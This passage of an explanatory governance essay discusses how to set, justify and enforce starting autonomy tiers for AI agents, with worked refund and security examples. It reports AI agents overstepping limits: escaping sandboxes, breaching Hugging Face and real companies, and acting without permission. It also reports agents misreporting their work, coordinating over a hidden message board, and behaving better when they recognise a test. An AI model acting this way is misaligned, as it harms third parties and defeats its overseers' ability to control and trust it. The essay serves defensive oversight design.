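Reviewers may also struggle to understand what they are approving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Other users turn off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. These reports don't show how common the practice is, but they show that users can remove the restrictions of a low starting tier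 without telling anyone.

Approval rates are a poor basis for promotion because reviewers who approve by reflex could get almost any agent promoted. The Cloud Security Alliance requires people to accept more than 95% of a Junior agent's recommendations before it is promoted. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and the figure Anthropic gave in August is higher. The healthcare team in the Alliance's example reported that people approved over 95% of its agent's recommendations unchanged, which could reflect a good agent or tired staff.

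Promotion can also happen too quickly. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds in an eight-hour day completes 50 in 12 minutes. It could then be promoted, and AWS doesn't require a person to approve the change. The Australian Signals Directorate wants safeguards so that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities".

An agent that starts at the lowest tier may also stay there too long. The Alliance sets a minimum time for each level but no maximum, so an agent could remain an Intern for a year because nobody has scheduled a promotion decision. An operator can correct a low start only if somebody is responsible for making that decision.

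### Two rivals, three agents

One alternative is to set the starting tier by the risk of the deployment context. Gamut, a vendor, does this in part in its *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)*, which has the same name and four levels as the Alliance's. Gamut scores the risk of an agent's capabilities, and a high score points to a lower starting level. Gamut says agents earn their level, but this rule lets some start higher than others.

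Another option is to start an agent on the highest tier whose tests it has passed. The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues are similar, but they set only a maximum level.

The table below applies all three approaches to a meeting summariser, the refund agent, and an agent that disconnects hacked computers from a company's network at night. The "always at the bottom" column follows the Alliance's levels and minimum times, and the other two columns are examples of what an operator might choose.

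| Agent | Always at the bottom | Start based on risk | Start based on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | Summarises any meeting it has access to, for whoever asks | Summarises ordinary meetings but can't open confidential ones | Also emails its summaries to everyone invited, if they are accurate enough |
| Refund agent | Reads complaints for two weeks, then proposes refunds, and pays small ones alone after six weeks at the earliest | Pays up to $50 from the first day, with a cap on the daily total | Pays up to the largest amount it handled well in tests |
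| Night security agent | Reports suspicious computers, but can't respond to attacks autonomously for at least 14 weeks | Disconnects laptops alone, but wakes an engineer before disconnecting a server | Disconnects the kinds of machine it judged correctly in simulated attacks |

The approaches nearly agree about the summariser because its whole job fits on the bottom tier. The Alliance lists document summarisation as work for an Intern, although emailing the summaries would require a higher level. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, the summariser would produce nothing at first, which seems excessive for meeting notes.

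Even the lowest tier may give the summariser too much access. If it can read every transcript, it might include planned redundancies in a summary for the wrong person. Assessing the data would reveal this risk, which a rule that treats reading as the safest permission can miss.

The approaches differ on how to treat the refund agent in its first six weeks. The risk-based start looks best because the two caps limit the loss from the first day, and the retailer can still review the first few hundred payments. Tests are less useful for choosing the limit because the supplier's invented complaints may not resemble the lies the retailer's customers tell.

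The disagreement is widest for the night security agent. If it has to ask for permission at 2 a.m. and the engineer wakes up at seven, an attacker has five hours to spread through the network. Let *P* be the probability that a suspicious computer really has been hacked, *D* the damage that disconnecting a hacked computer prevents, and *C* the cost of disconnecting a healthy one. Disconnecting it without waiting is worthwhile when

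P × D > (1 − P) × C, or equivalently P > C / (C + D).

Suppose that disconnecting a healthy laptop costs $500 in lost work, while disconnecting a hacked one prevents $20,000 of damage. The agent should then act if the chance of a real attack is above about 2.4%. For a server that takes customers' orders, the figures might be $50,000 and $100,000, which puts the threshold at about 33%. (All four amounts are invented.)

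An agent that is right about only one laptop in ten would be worth using on its first night, even though most people would call it unreliable. Making it wait 14 weeks would do the company more harm than its mistakes would. But the company has no good reason yet to believe that the agent is right about servers a third of the time, so an engineer should decide whether to disconnect those. The company should also cap the number of laptops the agent can disconnect in one night, since an attacker could fake signs of infection to trick it into disconnecting the whole company.

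The Five Eyes agencies would probably not consider this a low-risk task. Their caution is reasonable if the company already has engineers on duty overnight, or ordinary software that disconnects infected laptops by fixed rules, because delaying the agent then sacrifices less protection. If nobody is watching at night, keeping the agent on the bottom tier leaves the company exposed to attacks the agent might have stopped.

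Across these three agents, the risk-based start gives the most sensible results, with tests helping to settle unclear cases such as the servers. Its weakness is that someone has to rate the risk, and a team in a hurry to deploy its agent will be tempted to rate it low. A uniform rule is much harder to argue with, so an organisation that doesn't trust its own ratings could reasonably make the lowest tier the default and require a written reason from someone outside the team for any higher start.

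### What a low start has to specify

If an operator starts an agent at the lowest tier, it should decide in advance how long that period will last, what evidence it will look for, and who can end the period.

The Alliance measures the period in weeks and AWS measures it in actions, but either may not be enough by itself. An agent might see only a dozen cases in two quiet weeks, while a busy one could complete 50 actions before anybody has looked at the first. The operator should set a minimum for both and a date by which someone must decide.

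The evidence should come from work as close as possible to what the next tier allows. The night security agent, for instance, could record which servers it would have disconnected, and an engineer could compare the list with what happened. The operator also has to check the reviewers, and Weber and Taneja's planted checks would help with that.

The Cloud Security Alliance requires more approvals for promotion to higher levels. The technical and business owners can approve a promotion to Junior, the security team must also agree before an agent becomes a Senior, and a risk committee must agree before it becomes a Principal. This seems sensible because a Junior still needs approval for every action, while a Senior can do damage before anyone intervenes. Whoever decides should also be able to end the period early if the delay is doing more harm than the agent would, or to withdraw the agent.

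A retailer that starts its refund agent at draft-only could adopt the following policy. The agent drafts refunds until employees have reviewed at least 500 of them over at least three weeks, including one sale weekend. The retailer plants 20 wrong proposals among them, and if reviewers miss more than four, the retailer improves the reviewing and restarts the period. By 31 March, the head of finance, rather than the customer-service manager whose costs the agent cuts, chooses between a $50 limit, another month of drafts, and withdrawal. If she hasn't decided by then, the agent stops working, so the customer-service manager has a good reason to remind her of the deadline.

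## What evidence can justify a higher starting tier

Suppose the refund agent's supplier tells the head of finance that a month of drafts would be wasted because the agent is already good enough to pay $50 refunds on its first day. She could read the developer's published tests of the model, try the agent on invented complaints, let it propose refunds on real ones, or call other shops that use it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) calls for each step towards autonomy to be based on demonstrated reliability rather than "assumptions of readiness". She has to decide what counts as demonstrated reliability for an agent that has never worked for her.

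### The developer's system card

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much of what an operator would want to know about the model inside an agent, such as whether it respects warnings, resists prompt injection and stays honest with users when a search tool breaks. It also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

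The card describes only the model, while the refund agent also has the supplier's instructions and tools. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A good card is therefore a reason to prefer one model to another, but it provides little evidence about whether $50 is a safe limit.

A bad result can be enough to rule a model out. OpenAI says it put a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before internal use of Astra and similar models. In September 2026 it also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.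 It had also become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. An operator that compared models only on task completion might have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had shown a related problem when AISI ran it through simulated hacking exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. These percentages can't be applied to refunds, but they are another reason to enforce the refund limit in the payment system.

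OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the commentator thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 and not the shelved GPT-6.1, it doesn't show how much OpenAI fixed. A retailer whose agent runs on GPT-6.2 shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of which refunds went wrong.

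### Tests in a simulated workplace

The supplier or the retailer can test the whole agent. IMDA recommends checking whether it completes the task, asks for approval when it should, calls the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors. Testers should check every step, not only the final answer, and run the tests in an environment as close to the real one as they can safely make it.

Two of IMDA's case studies illustrate this. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments would leak data between departments. Testers logged in to restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, then compared the answers with those given to an authorised account. In the other case, Google and Singapore government agencies had an agent fill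 in applications for social assistance. It often included personal details that the application didn't need, and its logged reasoning sometimes contained the assumption that it had to include everything it had been given. A tester who checked only whether the applications went through would probably have missed the unnecessary details.

Tests like these are good evidence about action-space. If a restricted account can't reach the contracts in a faithful copy of the system, it probably can't reach them in the real one. The tests are weaker evidence about autonomy, because the retailer's customers will write complaints that no tester thought of.

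Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, would have the operator first write down what the tests need to cover. They call this the agent's "operational envelope" and define it as

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩.

The last column applies it to the refund agent.

| Part | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Actions the agent may take | Look up orders, pay up to $50, pass a case to an employee |
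| Σ | Subjects it may reason about | Orders, deliveries and returns |
| Φ | Conditions that must hold in every run | Never shows one customer another's data |
| Γ | Regulations that limit its decisions | Consumer law on refunds |
| Λ | Autonomy, from L0 (suggests) to L3 (acts alone and reports afterwards) | L2: acts within limits and asks when unsure |

A run complies only if every step stays within the agent's authorized limits. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file, the run fails even if the agent then pays the right refund.

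Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. This is sensible, but they present it as a design rule, and their experiments didn't test whether it makes agents safer. In their system, an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios may go live, a person decides on one that passes between 80% and 95%, and any agent below 80% is rejected. They call these thresholds illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%. A single pass rate counts serious and trivial failures equally, so an agent could qualify even if every scenario it failed was a data leak.

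The experiments mainly compared ways to write tests. An AI model used four methods to write 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. One method started from an "ontology", a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. Its scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented user personas. Its lead over a plain prompt (41%) and over the same material supplied as loose text (45%) wasn't statistically significant. Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in the agents. The ontology method caught 40% of them, the fewest of the four methods, while the best method caught 57%. When two other AI models wrote the scenarios, the ontology method caught 51% and 56%.

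Even the best method therefore missed more than half of the requirements, and every method missed at least 43% of the faults. These figures are uncertain because the same AI model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment, and one author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. Still, an operator who hears that an agent "passed all its tests" should ask what share of the agent's rules the tests covered.

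### Trials on real cases

In a "shadow mode" trial, the agent proposes actions on real cases while people still make the decisions. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. In simulated tests, they then found the cause, a rule that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. By law, the bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for a missed match.

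Shadow mode gives the retailer the best evidence available before the first day about how the agent judges complaints from the retailer's own customers. Employees should settle each case before they see the agent's proposal, since otherwise they may just agree with it. Someone also has to review the disagreements, because the employee may be wrong.

An agent's record with other operators is more useful the more their work resembles the retailer's. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began giving two coding assistants only to its own developers. The developers could use the assistants only on low-risk systems and couldn't connect them to outside tools. GovTech is now extending the assistants to developers in other agencies, who do similar work under similar rules. The first phase let GovTech fix network problems and cut the number of approval requests, but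 IMDA's account includes no failure rates.

The head of finance would learn less from the supplier's list of references, because a supplier recommends its happiest customers and leaves out the shops that gave up on the agent. She should ask how many refunds the agent has paid, how large they were, and how many someone checked. If the agent paid 50,000 refunds for a shop and the shop audited 100, it has good evidence about only those 100.

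### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose an agent handles *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing the trial without a failure. The last column shows what the bound would mean for an agent that pays 2,000 refunds a day.

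| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About 280 |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 120 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

In the earlier review-cost example, the retailer could leave $50 refunds unreviewed if the error rate was below 8.6%, and 34 error-free cases are enough to support a rate that low. For $20,000 payments, it would need about 14,000 error-free cases.

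A trial with one failure is still useful. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases. Repeating the trial until it comes out clean is a bigger problem, so the retailer should ask how many trials the supplier ran. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake, so a supplier that runs five such trials has a 90% chance of at least one clean result to show customers.

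The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent, but test cases are often variations on each other. Suppose the supplier's 300 complaints are really 30 stories, each reworded ten times. A rough formula for the number of independent cases they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of versions of each story and ρ measures how closely the results for one story agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 1, the 300 runs are worth only 30, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5.5%. IMDA recommends running the same tests several times, which is a good way to find out whether an agent is consistent, but ten runs of one case don't count as ten cases.

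A trial can easily miss a rare failure. One that happens once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 300. Missing it hardly matters if the failure costs the retailer $50, but matters a lot if it exposes the customer database. The situations that could lead to a severe failure may be rare too. If 2% of complaints ask for somebody else's details, a trial of 300 will include about six of them, and six clean results leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate for that kind of request. The retailer should test many more of these requests than it would normally receive and report the results separately.

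Attackers can raise an agent's failure rate because they look for the cases that fail. If one false story in 1,000 fools the agent, a fraudster who tries 1,000 different stories has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then keep using it. Thousands of honest complaints wouldn't reveal this weakness. The retailer can pay people to attack the agent before launch, which gives some idea of how hard it is to fool, but the retailer should still cap the agent's total payouts.

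### When a model recognises the test

A clean trial is also less informative if the agent behaves well in the test and worse once deployed. Models often recognise that they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI.

Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respect warnings, the real cases came from OpenAI's coding product, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

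A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that guessed the purpose correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found experimentally that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The sample was small, at six models, and the test cases only approximately match real ones.

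An agent that fails 5% of its tests may therefore have a higher or lower failure rate at work, and the retailer can't tell which from the score. Test scores are more useful for comparing agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

Developers can make their tests more realistic. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's older tests as tests with 99.72% probability, and that tests recreating the conditions of real use lowered the figure sharply. OpenAI said these tests predicted most risks well, but the prediction for one kind of failure was off by a factor of ten or more. With an error that large, 10% of refunds could be wrong instead of the expected 1%, which would make it a mistake to let refunds of up to $50 go unreviewed.

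Newer models may also recognize tests that older ones did not. According to results that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found test awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure isn't necessarily reassuring, because it counts only the cases where the model put its suspicion into words.

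The retailer can make the agent less likely to recognize a test by using last month's complaints and the real order records. The simulated payment tool should give the same replies as the real one, since inconsistent tool replies can reveal even a test built from real conversations, according to Infobae. Shadow mode also helps because the cases are live, although an agent might notice that its refunds never go through.

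OpenAI also has AI agents search for failures in its models. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such searches can find problems that a fixed set of tests would miss, but they don't measure how common the problems are, because the agents look for the worst cases.

### The first value of a trust score

A system that sets tiers from a trust score needs a first value for an agent that has no behaviour to score yet.

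In AWS's design, each agent gets a score from 0 to 100. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Agents that score 40 or below are in the lowest tier, and those that score above 90 are in the highest. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, so AWS doesn't have to guess a first score.

In AWS's scheme, a score of 50 falls in the second tier, where an agent can change records as well as read them. Starting an unknown agent at 50 as a neutral midpoint would therefore give it write access.

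Another option is to count the test results as if they were earlier work:

score = (w × t + s) / (w + n),

where *t* is the share of tests passed, *w* the number of live actions the tests count for, and *s* the number of successes in the first *n* live actions. Suppose the agent passed 99% of its tests but gets only 45 of its first 50 live refunds right, or 90%. If the tests count as 20 actions, its score is 92.6%. If they count as 1,000, it is 98.6%, and hardly anybody looking at the score would notice the problem. There is no established value for *w*, but the doubts about how well tests predict behaviour at work are a reason to keep it small.

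Scores based on live work have limits too. AWS scores an agent on its last 50 actions, and even 50 without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. An agent with zero on safety and perfect marks on everything else would still get 80 points, enough for the third of the four tiers, so AWS sets a separate minimum for safety. It also mixes made-up cases with known answers into the live work, which provides some evidence that doesn't depend on how carefully employees review the agent.

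The simplest solution is for a person to choose the starting tier, write down the evidence for it, and leave the score blank until the agent has done enough work. A manager who sees a score of 75 would then know that the agent earned it in that deployment.

### How much of the record survives an update

Tuan and Sanyal have the strictest rule about changes. The certificate an agent gets from their tests covers one version of its code, model and ontology. Any change to these voids the certificate, and no other agent can use it. The rule is easy to apply, but if an agent's instructions are stored in its code, a supplier that corrected a spelling mistake in them would need to have the agent tested again.

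IMDA suggests matching the review to the change. Rewording a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might need an immediate new risk assessment. AWS reruns its tests after any change to the prompt, configuration or tools, but doesn't mention resetting the agent's trust score.

An agent can behave differently on a new model even if its instructions stay the same. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests developers revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they switch to GPT-6.2, because the new model writes more briefly by default. The model may also stop and wait for confirmation when it isn't sure what the user wants. After such an update, the refund agent might send customers curt replies or leave more cases waiting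 for an employee.

But some of what the retailer has learned doesn't depend on the model:

| Change | What the retailer still knows | What it needs to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Whether the payment limit holds, and how often customers lie | The agent's judgement, its requests for help and its resistance to tricks |
| Reworded prompt | All of that, and roughly what the model can do | The rules that the new wording affects |
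| New tool | Roughly how well the agent does its old tasks | What the agent can do by combining the new tool with the others |

The retailer can still use the old cases to test a new model. If it has saved 3,000 complaints and knows the right refund for each, it could run the new model on all of them overnight instead of waiting for 3,000 new customers. If the new model makes no mistakes and the complaints are varied enough, the upper bound on its error rate is again about 0.1%.

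A replay has gaps, though. If the new model asks a customer a question that the old one didn't, the saved complaint won't contain an answer. The old complaints also won't include tricks that customers invent later. After a good replay, the retailer could keep the $50 limit and have an employee read every case for the first week. If the replay reveals new mistakes, the retailer should stay on the old model if the supplier allows it, and otherwise limit the agent to drafts again.

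## When an agent can reach more than its tier allows

Suppose the head of finance has good evidence that the refund agent can safely pay up to $50 on its own. She signs the assessment and the agent's recorded limit is $50, but the engineer who connected the agent left the payment system's own limit at $5,000. The agent can then pay a hundred times more than its tier allows.

Her reasoning depended on the $50 limit. On the earlier figures, 34 error-free cases were enough to support it, but a $5,000 limit would need about 3,500. The written limit can even make things worse, because employees who believe no mistake can cost more than $50 will probably check the log less carefully.

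### How the gap opens

Sometimes a limit exists only as an instruction in the agent's prompt. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such limits, and that different users tend to write them differently. The alternative is to withhold sensitive data from the agent, so that no prompt can make the agent reveal it. Terminal 3 says its payroll agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons for any flags, while secure hardware handles the salaries and bank details.

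The payment system can reject a $51 refund, but no fixed rule can catch every unwise promise to a customer. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

An agent's access can also grow beyond its tier if nobody checks the tier again after the first time. In the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical case of the hijacked procurement agent, the organisation had granted the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. It evaluated the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and over time other agents came to rely on the agent's outputs.

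A stricter review on the first day could have narrowed the agent's access. The organisation also needed to review the permissions again, because no first-day review could have revealed that other agents would later trust whatever this one produced.

Some systems check permissions only when the agent starts. If the retailer cuts the refund limit from $50 to $20 at noon, an agent that loaded its limit at nine may keep issuing refunds of up to $50 until somebody restarts it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking identity and authorisation for each request.

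An agent can also get access through other software. A refund agent with no permission to read supplier contracts could still leak them if it can question an internal assistant that has read them. Its real access includes whatever it can get other agents and tools to do, unless those agents and tools check whom they are acting for.

Stability Solutions, a data company based in the United States and Singapore, faced this problem when it built a public-facing agent called Howard. The company's 26 internal agents have access to as much information as possible. According to IMDA's case study, Howard has a separate memory, built from a dataset that the internal agents select, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. Howard can't reveal a trade secret that isn't in its memory, but this protection depends on the internal agents' judgement about what to include. The company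 expects to drop the vetting as Howard improves, and would then rely more heavily on that judgement.

### An open connection at Anthropic

A test environment can be open to the internet even when everyone responsible for it believes it is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills.

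Anthropic intended the models to attack fictional targets and have no internet access. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test environment had a live internet connection that neither knew about.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

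The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. It says it will expand its monitoring of test transcripts and check its vendors more rigorously.

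Anthropic had also told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, which was false and led them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A retailer running a shadow-mode trial could make the same mistake by telling the agent that its payments are simulated when the live payment tool is connected. The agent would then have less reason to be careful with real money. An instruction that describes a limit should therefore be accurate, even if another control is supposed to enforce it.

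Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The check could have been as simple as trying to open a public website from the test machine.

### A tested sandbox at OpenAI

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a harder case, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They could install software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the restrictions varied by workload, and many workloads shared one login to this service by design.

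OpenAI had limited each agent's direct access. The agents couldn't reach the internet, but the package service could. Agents got around the limit by exploiting flaws in the service, including previously unknown ones, to make it connect on their behalf. They had also used the shared login to leave one another notes, which didn't require exploiting a flaw.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production server workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

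OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents had more access than it intended. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the paths it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

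Some of the evidence about what the agents did comes from outside investigators. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary with the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at that week, so the account of the missed signals in May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

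OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests ran and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It is building more isolated sandboxes. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning during tool-using tests and reinforcement learning. Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. An operator could usefully copy that rule because it makes pausing the default. In June, the tests continued because nobody had decided to stop them.

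### Do these cases apply to ordinary agents?

A retailer might reply that its refund agent is nothing like these agents. The companies had told their models to find and exploit weaknesses, and turned off many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype OpenAI never planned to release. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did.

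A test that OpenAI built after the incident also supports this objection. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, which is good evidence that the test setting mattered. But a retailer's agent may run with its supplier's prompt and software instead, so the retailer can't assume the same reduction.

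Agents also behaved this way outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent was working on a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to break through the package service to reach them, and failed. Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent took full control of its machine and changed the time.

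These models were still in training, so the examples don't show how often a finished product would do the same. They suggest that an agent may start to test its limits when it can't complete an ordinary task. In the hacking test, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The retailer should therefore give its agent an easy way to hand over a complaint it can't settle, such as one whose order record is missing.

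The objection is weakest against Anthropic's case. A company and its supplier misunderstood each other about a network connection, which could happen at any retailer. The models then got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. An open connection is dangerous even if the agent never looks for it, because an outsider can instruct the agent to use it.

The retailer can reasonably worry less than OpenAI about its agent discovering unknown flaws, but that doesn't excuse leaving a known kind of access open. That mistake would do more harm with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved partly because it sometimes acted without permission.

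### Testing the limits before launch

For OpenClaw and similar agents, IMDA advises organisations to attempt disallowed actions before deployment and confirm that the restrictions work. The advice suits any agent with a starting tier. For the refund agent, the tests might be:

| Limit on paper | Forbidden attempt | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of up to $50 per order | Pay a test customer $51, then try two payments of $30 for another order | The payment system rejects the $51 and the second $30 |
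| Access only to the customer's own orders | Open a second test customer's order during the first one's complaint | The order system returns nothing |
| No deletion | Delete a dummy customer record | The record stays |
| An employee approves each reply | Send a reply when no employee is available | The reply stays unsent |
| No access to outside websites | Open a public web page | The connection fails |
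| Changes to the limit apply immediately | Cut the limit to $20, then pay $30 without restarting the agent | The payment system rejects it |

Besides asking the agent to do these things, the tester should send the $51 payment request straight to the payment system with the agent's own credentials. If the agent declines to pay, that shows only that the model followed an instruction this time, not that the payment system would have blocked the payment. Dummy customers and the retailer's own test account keep the damage small if a limit fails.

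The tests also need to cover indirect access. When Knovel tested City Developments' internal agent for leaks, it paired each of seven user accounts with each of four areas of the business, for 28 combinations. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. The retailer could similarly list every tool and agent that its refund agent can call, and try to get forbidden data through each.

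This kind of launch test would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but it might have missed OpenAI's problem. The way out of OpenAI's sandbox depended on flaws nobody knew about, so an ordinary attempt to open a website would have failed, as intended. OpenAI's answer is to use several overlapping, independent controls. For instance, the retailer could pay refunds from a separate account and deposit $5,000 in it each morning, enough for 100 refunds of $50. If the payment limit fails, the agent still can't spend more than the balance.

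Suppose, for illustration, that each of these two controls has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If one engineer sets both from the same mistaken spreadsheet, that chance could be as high as 5%. Someone other than the engineer who configured the limits should therefore run the tests.

The retailer should record who that was, along with the date, the version of the agent, each forbidden attempt and its result. The name matters because Anthropic and Irregular each had a part in the test environment, and neither had confirmed that the connection was closed. At OpenAI, one team had seen forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' message board was. The record should also name the person who must act if a test fails. The head of finance should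 see the results before she lets the agent start.

The tests need to be repeated because, as OpenAI points out, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can accidentally open a gap. If a gap is equally likely to open at any time, a test every 90 days will leave it open for 45 days on average, compared with half a day for a nightly test. A short program can run most of the tests in the table. If the $51 payment ever goes through, the program should revoke the agent's credentials and call the person named in the record.
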